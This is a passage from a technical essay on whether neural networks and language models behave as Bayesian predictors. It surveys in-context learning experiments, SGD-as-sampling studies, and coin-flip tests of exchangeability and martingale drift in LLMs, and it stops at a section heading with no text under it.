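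The same approach can produce the posterior itself. In the fever example, the programmer knows which rate generated each sequence and can use that rate as the label. Of the 576 sequences that begin with three fevers, 512 come from the 80% rate, so the output with the lowest log loss is 512/576 = 8/9, which is the doctor's posterior for that hypothesis. When the unknowns are continuous, the network has to output a whole distribution over them. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues did this in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025) for several families of statistical model, including generalised linear models and models with hidden factors. They compared their transformer with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior separately for each data set. The transformer did better on some comparisons and worse on others.

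All of these networks learn a prior from their training tasks, and a real problem may come from a different distribution. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch need not matter much. Suppose we know how many fevers each of n patients had last year and want to estimate each patient's underlying rate. A patient with nine fevers may just have had a bad year, so her estimate should probably be lower than nine. How much lower depends on how the rates vary in the population, which we have to infer from the other patients' counts.

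They generated training data from imaginary populations, each containing only a few different rates, chosen at random and mixed in random proportions. They prove that for any real population whose rates stay below a known limit, even if it doesn't resemble the imaginary ones, the exact Bayesian estimates under this training prior soon become almost as good as those of someone who knows the population. The extra squared error shrinks nearly in proportion to 1/n. This works because the training prior gives some weight to populations close to any such population, and with enough patients the evidence outweighs the prior.

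The theorem concerns the exact Bayesian estimates, so Cannella and colleagues also checked whether a transformer computes them. They limited the training prior to 2, 5 or 10 possible populations, which made the exact calculation easy. The distance between the transformer's estimates and the exact ones was small compared with the extra error the exact estimates had on the test populations.

They also explain how the network handles inputs longer than its training sequences. Their transformer has no position markers, and under their model of how it handles length, its output depends only on the proportions of different values in the input, so repeating the whole input doesn't change the output. In the fever example, a network of this kind trained on sequences of three patients would treat six fevers out of six like three out of three, and give the 80% hypothesis a posterior of 8/9 instead of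 the correct 64/65. Bayes' rule gives 8/9 if we raise the likelihood to the power 3/6, which counts each patient as half an observation.

In general the power is the training length divided by the new length, and statisticians call the result a fractional posterior. More patients still help because they make the proportions more accurate, but the training length limits how confident the network can become. Cannella and colleagues compared their transformers with fractional posteriors of various powers, and the closest match was near the predicted power in each case. A transformer trained on 512 counts kept improving on longer inputs, but its gains eventually levelled off. The theorem doesn't cover transformers with position markers, such as those of Agarwal and colleagues.

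### Tasks outside the training set

The fever-count result depends on a training prior that gives weight to populations near every possible one. If a network is trained only on illnesses with fever rates of 80% and 40%, then tested on an illness with a rate of 10%, the exact Bayesian answer never falls below 40%, however many patients the network sees, because the prior gives no weight to any lower rate.

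In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on varying numbers of linear regression tasks while keeping the total number of training sequences fixed. With up to about 64 tasks, the network's error closely tracked that of the exact Bayesian predictor for those tasks, and the network could not solve new ones. With enough tasks, it could solve new ones, and its predictions departed from the Bayesian answer for its training tasks. In one set of runs with small transformers, this change came at about 2,900 tasks. Training for four times as long gave similar results, so the departure was probably not just due to unfinished training.

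A network at the lowest possible loss would be Bayesian for its training tasks, whether there were 64 or a million, by the log-loss theorem and its counterpart for squared error. The networks trained on many tasks must therefore have missed the minimum, and they were more useful as a result. They are "non-Bayesian" only with respect to the finite list of tasks they trained on. Above the threshold, their learning curves resembled those of a network with an unlimited supply of tasks. The target for that network is also a posterior predictive, with a prior spread over the whole range of tasks. So the networks trained on many tasks were probably close to Bayesian for a broader prior than the one in their training data.

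New inputs can also cause errors when the tasks, and therefore the right rule, stay the same. Wakayama and Suzuki study the case where the values of x follow a different distribution in the new examples than in training. The posterior variance then depends only on the new distribution, not on training. Their upper limit on the Bayes gap grows in proportion to how far, on average, one would have to move the training distribution to turn it into the new one. A network that is almost exactly Bayesian on familiar inputs may therefore be clearly wrong on unfamiliar ones.

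### Beliefs in the activations

The comparisons so far concern outputs, and a network could match the exact answers without representing the posterior internally. When the process is known, researchers can look for such a representation. Mikulik and colleagues compared both the behaviour and the internal computations of their networks with those of Bayes-optimal agents. They report that the computations are similar in structure, in the sense that one can approximately simulate the other.

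Agarwal and colleagues examined the attention layers of their code-learning transformer. Attention matches a "query" from the current position against "keys" from earlier ones. In the first layer, the keys for different inputs were closer to perpendicular than random vectors would be, which helps the network tell the inputs apart. In deeper layers, attention concentrated on the entries that the evidence had not ruled out. Removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold. Agarwal and colleagues interpret these results as a three-stage process in which the network lays out the hypotheses, eliminates those the evidence contradicts, and refines its confidence. The removal experiment shows that every layer is necessary, but not that each layer performs a step of Bayes' rule.

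Part of their evidence for the last stage has a simpler explanation. Late in training, the attention outputs spread out along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior, and the network became more accurate when few options remained. But if every input is new, the entropy in this task depends only on how many pairs the network has seen. The curve is then also ordered by position, so a network could produce it just by counting pairs.

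The hidden Markov task doesn't have this problem, because its entropy rises and falls with the symbols. In Mamba's last layer, the activations (the numbers its units produce) formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. A weighted sum of these activations accounted for 40% of the variation in the exact entropy, compared with 0.4% for the LSTM, which had failed the task. So the network that tracked the hidden state well also held more information about the uncertainty, though a weighted sum recovered far from all of it.

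Shai and colleagues found a closer match in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol from Mess3, a process with three hidden states. The posterior over these states is three probabilities that sum to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. Plotting the points for all possible symbol sequences produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

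The researchers recorded the transformer's residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, for every input and position. They then fitted a linear map, a set of weighted sums, from these numbers to the exact posterior. The points it produced closely resembled the fractal, although the training data did not include the hidden states. A closer resemblance was also associated with a lower log loss.

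The researchers chose the map to fit the posterior, so the result shows that the information is present in a simple form, but it does not by itself show that the network uses it. A stronger test would be to change the activations so that the encoded posterior moves to a chosen point in the triangle, then check whether the network's predictions match those Bayes' rule gives for that point.

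## Whether training itself resembles Bayesian updating over weights

The posteriors in those experiments were over something in the task, such as a fever rate or a hidden state. One can also apply Bayes' rule to the network's own weights. Each complete setting of the weights, w, is then a hypothesis about how answers depend on inputs. A prior P(w) gives every setting a probability before training, and the training data D, with inputs x₁, …, xₙ and answers y₁, …, yₙ, update it:

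P(w | D) ∝ P(w) × P(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, w)

The prediction for a new input x averages the outputs of all the settings, weighted by their posteriors:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw

The product of the likelihoods equals e raised to minus the total log loss, so if two settings of the weights have the same prior probability and one has a total loss lower by 1, its posterior is about 2.7 times as high. Ordinary training looks for one setting with a low loss and uses only that one. Many developers add a penalty on large weights, which is equivalent to a bell-curve prior centred on zero, but training still produces a single setting.

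Suppose that two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, have the same prior, and together hold nearly all the posterior probability. For a new patient, one gives a 0.1 probability of illness and the other gives 0.9, so the averaged prediction is about 0.5. Training returns only one of the two, perhaps depending on the random starting weights, and its output looks confident either way. Picking one at random gives an expected log loss of 1.20 whether the patient is ill or well, while the average gives a loss of 0.69.

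An output of 0.5 is ambiguous too. It may mean that half of such patients are ill, which is randomness in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), or that the data don't settle what fraction are ill, which is ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). If the first patient turns out to be ill, the two kinds of uncertainty lead to different predictions for a second patient with the same symptoms. If both weight settings gave 0.5, the probability for the second patient is still 0.5. If one gave 0.1 and the other 0.9, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the setting that gave 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.9, and the new prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

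The spread of outputs across settings shows this difference, which a single output cannot show. A yes-or-no event with probability 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. When the settings disagree, 0.09 of that comes from randomness within each setting and 0.16 from the disagreement between them. When both settings give 0.5, all of the variance comes from randomness within each setting.

### Approximating the average

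A Bayesian neural network is one whose user keeps a distribution over the weights instead of a single setting. The exact integral is out of reach for large networks, so practitioners approximate it with samples. One method, which *BayesDLL* (2023) describes, is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It takes the usual steps on small random batches of examples and adds random noise to every weight at each step:

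new w = w + (η/2) × slope of [ln P(w) + (n/B) × ln P(batch | w)] + √η × noise

Here η is the step size, n the number of training examples and B the number in the batch. Without the noise, the weights would climb towards a peak of the posterior. The noise keeps them moving, and for small steps and long runs, the time they spend in each region is roughly proportional to its posterior probability. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, but saving many copies of a large network takes a lot of storage.

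A simpler method is an ensemble, in which the developer trains several networks from different random starts and averages their outputs. In the example, about half of the networks should give 0.1 and half 0.9, for an average near 0.5. But this works only if training produces each kind of network in proportion to its posterior probability. If training produced the 0.9 kind four times out of five, the ensemble would give 0.74.

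### Counting what training finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues measured how closely stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method of training on small random batches, resembles Bayesian sampling. They defined a function by the labels a network gives to a fixed set of test images, so two networks with different weights but the same labels count as the same function. They then compared the probability that SGD, started from random weights, ends at a given function with the probability that randomly drawn weights produce that function, counting only draws that classify every training example correctly. The second probability is a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the distribution of starting weights.

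In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. It was trained on 10,000 images and tested on 100. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the test images as even or odd, and each counts as a different function. To estimate the first probability, the researchers trained the network up to a million times, stopping each run when it classified all the training images correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

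The second probability is too hard to estimate by drawing weights at random, because hardly any draw fits 10,000 images. They instead used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that random networks match exactly in the limit of infinitely wide layers. They conditioned it on the training data and drew a million functions from it.

The two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten for the most common functions. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total probability in each case. Functions found in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws.

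Mingard and colleagues found strong correlations in other settings, including convolutional networks (a design for images) on pictures of clothing, an LSTM on film reviews and a small network on radar data. The correlation also held for four variants of SGD. It was weaker when they trained on log loss, possibly because the Bayesian estimate then needed a further approximation. Training details still had an effect. With one SGD variant, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the prior was the same.

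The two methods agreed much less when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. Average error was 13.4% for training and 5.8% for the Bayesian draws. This experiment is the closest to the illness example, where patients with the same symptoms are sometimes ill and sometimes well. The comparison turned every output into a yes or no, so it doesn't test whether outputs between 0 and 1 are correct.

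### Are networks "fundamentally Bayesian"?

A blog post summarising this research called neural networks "fundamentally Bayesian", and AI safety researchers debated the claim online. Some accepted the finding but disliked the label. They thought the main point was that networks generalise well because of their architecture and starting weights, not because of anything special about SGD. One of them had expected something very different from the word "Bayesian".

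One of the paper's authors conceded that the label could mislead, and that the correspondence holds only for some distributions of starting weights. If every weight starts at zero, the prior gives all its probability to one setting and no data can change it, whereas SGD will usually move the weights. The author also pointed out that even if SGD is roughly Bayesian, exact Bayesian inference might not generalise better, since SGD may add a useful bias of its own.

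Another critic objected that the paper's plots had no statistical measure of fit and often showed large departures from equality. After a rough calculation, this critic came to agree that the prior explains most of the preference for functions that generalise, though SGD may also contribute a little. Others doubted that the Gaussian process is a good stand-in for realistic networks.

I think the label is misleading for a further reason, which matters more for reading a network's outputs.

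Even if training sampled exactly from the posterior over weights, each run would produce only one sample. In the two-setting example, a run would be equally likely to produce the network that outputs 0.1 or the one that outputs 0.9, and neither network would output the average, 0.5.

### Why a search might resemble sampling

Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic explanation. The share of weight space that produces a function can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions. A function with a vastly larger share can probably also be reached from far more starting points, whatever route training takes. This fits the finding that randomising the labels reduced the differences in share and weakened the agreement.

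An older argument starts from the randomness of the batches. In Mandt, Hoffman and Blei's *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size first moves toward a minimum of the loss and then fluctuates around it. With the right settings, the distribution of the weights during this second phase approximates the posterior. Smith and Le's *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample from a posterior at some "temperature" if the noise were equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere in weight space. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes that batch noise is more structured than this.

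A temperature of T raises the likelihood to the power 1/T, as in a fractional posterior. After three fevers, the doctor's odds for the 80% hypothesis are 8 to 1, which is a posterior of 0.89. A temperature of 2 lowers the odds to √8 to 1 and the posterior to 0.74, while a temperature of 0.5 raises them to 64 to 1 and 0.98. A process that samples from a tempered posterior can therefore be too cautious or too confident. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives a temperature that rises with the step size and falls with the batch size.

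Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, adjusted for which regions it can reach. This result is only local, but an ensemble must sample all regions in the right proportions. These arguments also concern long runs, whereas Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped training as soon as the network fit the training data perfectly.

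Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that real training probably does not sample from the posterior. Even Langevin dynamics, which does so in principle, would need unrealistically long runs. They find it more plausible that training reaches each low-loss region with probability proportional to its prior volume but does not sample correctly within it. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a chance of about 1 in 10^360,000,000 that random starting weights would behave almost identically to the trained network.

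### Guess and check

For very small problems, one can draw weights at random until a draw fits the data. This method, called guess and check, produces an exact sample from the posterior. Peleg and Hein used it in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) with at most 32 training examples and two classes, and the resulting networks generalised worse than those from SGD. Random guessing would label all 32 examples correctly about once in four billion tries, so the method can't handle many more examples.

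Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 training images and ten classes by using networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1. An algorithm from statistical physics estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy for their basic network, comparing typical settings that fit all the training images with the results of gradient descent:

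| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as data grow, which would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with more favourable ones from larger data sets. The advantage does shrink in percentage points, but the ratio of errors grew on the digits, where random settings made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Even similar accuracy would not show that the two methods find the same functions.

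*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent and posterior sampling differ in one simplified setting. The networks reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries, when the true table has a simple structure. Posterior sampling is done by guess and check, which draws random weights until some fit the data. As the layers get wider, this becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data, although earlier work had shown that gradient descent succeeds. The paper also proves that, for networks without nonlinear functions, guess and check approaches perfect accuracy as layers are added. Whether posterior sampling works well therefore depends on the prior that the architecture creates, and gradient descent can succeed where that prior is poor.

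### A guarantee for the average

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a limit on the errors of a learner that does use the full average over weights. The learner predicts N yes-or-no labels one at a time and updates its posterior after seeing each answer. For any weight setting w* and any tolerance ε, the expected log loss, measured in bits, satisfies

total loss of the average ≤ total loss of w* + C + Nε

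C is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the prior's volume taken up by networks whose log probabilities match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. If that share is 1/1,024, C is 10 bits.

The doctor with two fever rates illustrates the proof. Each hypothesis has half the prior, so C is 1 bit and ε can be zero. She assigns three fevers in a row a probability of (0.512 + 0.064)/2 = 0.288, while the 80% hypothesis assigns them 0.512. Her extra loss is log₂(0.512/0.288), or 0.83 bits. It never exceeds 1 bit, however many patients follow, because her average always includes half the probability assigned by the better hypothesis.

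The bound doesn't require the inputs to come from one distribution. It still holds if an animal classifier sees outdoor photographs first and indoor ones later, as long as the learner keeps receiving the right answers. It is useful only if some w* predicts both kinds well and C is not too large. Bushnaq leaves open how large C is in practice, but the Pythia estimate, which concerns a similar quantity, corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. That averages 0.012 bits per prediction over 100 billion predictions, but 1,200 bits per prediction over the first million, which is too loose to be useful.

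The proof relies on averaging and continued updating, so it doesn't apply to the single setting that SGD returns. If patients like the one in the first example usually turned out to be ill, the average would soon move from 0.5 towards 0.9, while a network fixed at the other setting would keep giving 0.1.

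## General language models as predictors of simple random sequences

Transformers trained only on codes or hidden Markov processes come very close to the exact posterior predictive. A general language model is trained on ordinary text instead, but it also picks up patterns from the examples in a prompt.

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Sang Michael Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is also Bayesian. If every document has a hidden concept, such as its subject or format, that influences all its words, then a model has to infer that concept from the words so far to predict the next word well. The same applies to a prompt full of examples. This is the earlier argument that log loss makes the posterior predictive the target, with the concept as θ.

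*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) points out that the proof assumes that the model predicts its training text perfectly and that the text comes from a hidden Markov model. Neither assumption holds for real models trained on English prose, so the hypothesis needs testing. Coin flips are a good test because the exact answer is easy to compute.

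### The exact forecast for a coin

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of landing heads, and every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. This is a uniform prior. The probability of a particular sequence of n flips with h heads is then an average over θ:

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ = h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!

If all biases of a coin are considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of a particular sequence of 10 flips with 7 heads is 1/1,320. The probability of the same sequence followed by another head is 1/1,980. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of a head on the next flip, 1,320/1,980, or 8/12. In general, after h heads in n flips, the probability is (h + 1)/(n + 2), as though the reasoner had seen one extra head and one extra tail.

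The formula contains only h and n, so the flips are exchangeable. For example, all 120 orders of 7 heads and 3 tails are equally probable and lead to the same forecast of 8/12.

The forecast also has no predictable trend. A head on the next flip, which has probability 8/12, would raise it to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. Its expected value after the next flip is therefore

8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 104/156 = 8/12

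A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, so researchers call this the martingale property. Both this property and the irrelevance of order hold for every prior, so we can check them without knowing what prior a model has, if it has one. Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that anyone who treats an endless sequence of flips as exchangeable predicts them exactly as a Bayesian with some prior over θ would.

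Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* that a model can ignore the order of past data and still not be exchangeable. For example, a forecaster might give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip and 0.9 on every later one, whatever the earlier results. The order of past flips never affects these forecasts, but "head, tail" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and "tail, head" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This forecaster violates the martingale property because the forecast is certain to rise after the first flip.

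The martingale property isn't sufficient either. If a forecaster moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each tail, a forecast of p becomes 0.9p + 0.1p = p on average. The forecasts therefore form a martingale, even though the latest flip always counts most.

### Drift in long continuations

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. For the coin task, they told each model in the prompt that the flips were independent and came from one coin with an unknown bias, and then listed 20, 50 or 100 flips. Each model wrote 200 continuations. They compared the share of heads in the first half of the continuations with the share in the second half, which should be equal apart from chance. They also checked whether each flip was as closely related to a flip further on as to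 the next one. To allow for chance, they ran the same checks on continuations from an exact Bayesian model with a uniform prior.

After seeing 50 flips and writing 25 more, most of the models stayed within the range that chance allows, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models left this range more often when they wrote 100 more. Llama 2 and Mistral also wrote 1,000 flips after seeing 100, and their continuations drifted steadily towards one of the two outcomes.

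This may be partly because small failures accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance at each step of no longer treating the text as coin flips, this would happen in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. Falck and colleagues anticipated this, so they relied mainly on shorter continuations and discarded those with unusual averages.

The other two tasks gave clearer violations. One used numbers drawn from a bell curve with an unknown centre and a variance of 1, and the prompt stated the variance. With the centre at −1, every model except GPT-3.5 drifted even in short continuations. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of 0.71, which is lower than any Bayesian predictor could produce, because uncertainty about the centre can only add to the variance of 1. The last task described in words whether each patient had a fever and whether they had a disease. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4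 deviated from the Bayesian range.

An unusual prior can't explain these results, because the martingale property holds for all priors. The chance range depends on the prior, but after 50 flips the choice of prior changed it by only about 0.0001. Falck and colleagues therefore conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This conclusion is sound for exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data.

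Drift means that a model's probability of a head on the twelfth flip differs from its probability of a head on the eleventh. This doesn't break the rules of probability for strings, which an autoregressive model can't do. By the chain rule, the model's forecast for the twelfth flip, averaged over its own probabilities for the eleventh, equals the probability it already gives to a head on the twelfth. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin was slowly changing would also forecast this way, but the prompt had ruled out a changing coin.

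Falck and colleagues also examined how quickly the models become more certain as they see more evidence. A forecast of 0.5 fits both a fair coin and a coin that always lands the same, unknown way. Long continuations distinguish the two, because their shares of heads cluster near 0.5 for the fair coin and near 0 and 1 for the other. For a Bayesian, the spread of these shares narrows at a known rate as more flips are observed. It narrowed too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

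GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training worsened their results. That would fit the log-loss theorem, which doesn't cover instruction tuning, but two models are little evidence.

### How much weight old flips get

Researchers can also supply real flips and measure the model's probability of heads after each one. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, using open models of up to 12 billion parameters. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in words had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing flips in the prompt worked better, and three were enough to improve the forecasts considerably,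 though even after 100 the forecasts did not fully match the true bias.

To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues fitted a modified version of Bayes' rule to their forecasts. The rule keeps a running count of heads, α, and one of tails, β, and forecasts α/(α + β). At each step it multiplies both counts by a discount factor γ, then adds 1 to the count for the latest result. With γ = 1 and both counts starting at 1, this is the exact rule for a uniform prior. With γ below 1, old flips fade, and the total weight of all past flips can never exceed 1/(1 − γ). The table gives the best-fitting γ for the three models tested both ways, with that limit in brackets:

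| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with "a slight discount factor", and they attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updates. But at γ = 0.88 the discount is not slight, because the order of the flips changes the forecast. Seven heads followed by three tails give 0.55, and three tails followed by seven heads give 0.79, while the exact answer is 0.67 for both. Discounting also limits the model's memory, so its uncertainty stops shrinking after a few flips. The discounted rule still satisfies the martingale property exactly for any γ, so testing for that property alone would not reveal the problem.

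However, Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to sequences in which the coin's probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through. A predictor that allows for such a change should discount old flips, so the fitted values may not describe how the same models treat a steady coin.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 flips of coins with a fixed bias. It compared each forecast with (h + 1)/(n + 2), where h is the number of heads in the n flips so far. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The prompt included the running totals of heads and tails, so the errors can't have come from miscounting.

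The overshoot may come from the prompt, which told the model to predict the next flip and to answer only "A" or "B". For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, the best single guess is always heads, and a model trained to give good answers might put nearly all its probability on that guess. The message format also affected the smallest Qwen model's average error, which was 0.26 with one flip per message and 0.15 with ten.

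### Pricing the violations in log loss

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data. They object to treating every violation, however small, as a refutation, and propose measuring how much it increases log loss. When the data follow the distribution the Bayesian predictor assumes, a model's expected extra loss over a sequence is the sum of the KL divergences between the Bayesian forecast and the model's at each step.

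They then separate out the part of this cost that comes from order. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, which doesn't depend on order, q_g the model's forecast when the data arrive in order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over all the orders considered. Then

average over g of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

J is the average drop in log loss from using q̄ instead of the forecast for one arbitrary order. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It is zero if order makes no difference.

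The discounted rule gives forecasts of 0.55 and 0.79 for two orders when the exact answer is 0.67. Their expected log loss is about 0.04 and 0.06 bits higher than that of the exact answer, so a single order loses an extra 0.05 bits on average. The mean of the two forecasts is 0.67, which has almost no extra loss, so J accounts for nearly all of the 0.05 bits.

Chlon and colleagues measured these costs in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, for coins and for sequences of four symbols. The Bayesian in this comparison starts with half an extra observation of each outcome instead of one, which makes little difference in long sequences. After 256 observations, the extra loss on the next one was:

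| Data | Model | One order (bits) | Averaged over orders (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 7B | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Coin | 14B | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Four symbols | 7B | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Four symbols | 14B | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The last column uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but the two directions give nearly the same value for differences this small. Averaging over orders removed most of the error, so the error came largely from how the models responded to order.

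The models' excess loss of 0.011 to 0.039 bits is small compared with the entropy of a fair coin, which is 1 bit per flip, but large compared with what an exact Bayesian loses. After seeing 256 flips, an exact Bayesian loses only about 0.003 bits on the next one because it doesn't know the coin's bias. The models' excess on coins is four to seven times that. Together, the two losses make the models' predictions about as good as those of an exact Bayesian who has seen only 30 to 50 flips.

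Most of the order sensitivity seems to come from the position markers. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the markers at the beginning of each example, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21, although the log loss rose slightly. They also copied part of the 7B model's activations from a prompt with one count of heads into a prompt with a different count. This shifted the next-flip scores by more than 85% of the difference between the two prompts, while random changes of the same kind had almost no effect. This is close to the intervention that the belief-state experiments lacked. The result shows that the model uses the counts it has stored, but not that it uses them as Bayes' rule requires.

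With four coin flips in the prompt, the models' order-averaged forecasts were closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to those of the simplest non-Bayesian predictor, which forecasts the observed frequency, h/n. The difference was 0.13 to 0.15 bits. After four heads in a row, the frequency predictor gives tails a probability of zero, whereas the Bayesian predictor, which adds half an observation to each count, gives it 0.1. By 256 flips the two predictors nearly coincide, so the comparison can't distinguish them. Neither the Bayesian reference nor a predictor that adds one to each count fit the models consistently better. Adding one is also Bayesian, with a uniform prior, so the evidence favours some Bayesian rule over pure counting but doesn't identify the prior.

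The figures may understate the models' loss because Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the forecasts before scoring them, giving each side of a coin a probability of at least 0.5%. This can raise the measured loss by at most 0.0145 bits, but it can lower it by any amount if a model is sometimes nearly certain and wrong. The extra loss was also larger on harder data. When the 7B model had to predict the next digit in a list of number pairs related by a noisy straight line, its extra loss after 100 pairs was 0.13 bits, and it was 0.32 bits when each result depended on two inputs.

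Outside these artificial tasks, the effect of order on loss varies. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, averaging the 7B model's forecasts over 16 orders of the examples lowered log loss by only 0.0023 nats, from 0.7235. On questions whose prompts contained several passages of evidence, reordering the passages raised the same model's loss by about 0.10 nats per token and Llama 3.1 8B's by about 0.01.

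The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Falck and colleagues showed that no prior reproduces the predictions of the models they tested, and the reply does not contradict this. Chlon and colleagues showed that, for two small models on very simple data, the departures from Bayesian prediction added little log loss and mostly disappear when one averages over orderings of the data. That may be good enough for forecasting only the next item, but having a model fill in the missing half of a clinical trial, an example from Falck and colleagues, requires long continuations, where the drift was worst. None of the experiments included the strongest models of 2026, so the size of the departures in those models is unknown.

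### Drift when a model repeats its answer

People more often use language models to answer questions than to predict coin flips. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one continuous list, and recorded the model's probabilities for all the options after each answer. The model learns nothing new about the question from its own answers, so its probabilities should stay the same on average.

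Drift was the distance between the model's probabilities for the next answer and its probabilities for an answer several places later, with the later probabilities averaged over sampled continuations. This distance was then averaged over questions. In an example with Llama, the average forecast shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled.

In Falck and colleagues' coin experiments, the problem grew with the length of the continuation, whereas in Kim and colleagues' experiments it appeared at the start. This is probably because Falck and colleagues' prompts gave the models at least 20 observations to imitate, while Kim and colleagues' models started with an empty list.

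Two methods reduced the drift. One was to ask the question in the ordinary way several times, in separate conversations, and put the resulting "seed" answers at the start of the list. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its forecast for an early answer matched its average forecast for a later one. Fine-tuning reduced the drift for both models and all three question sets, and it worked best when combined with seed answers.

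Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but their accuracy figures are evidence against this. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama answered 78% correctly when asked directly. When the researchers instead took its answer from a long list, accuracy was 50% with no seed answers, 74% with one, and 78% with five. The list had settled in every case, so settling does not by itself show that a model has reached its best estimate.

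An absence of drift also does not show that the probabilities are sensible. A model that chose its first answer at random and then repeated it forever would have no drift, because its average forecast would stay the same. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian prediction, and in their results less drift did not always mean better calibration.

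## Whether language models' probabilities for propositions obey the rules of probability

An autoregressive model's probabilities for strings always fit one joint distribution, but its probabilities for propositions need not. Researchers have to extract the probabilities for propositions from the model before checking them, and the method they choose affects the result.

### Getting a probability from a language model

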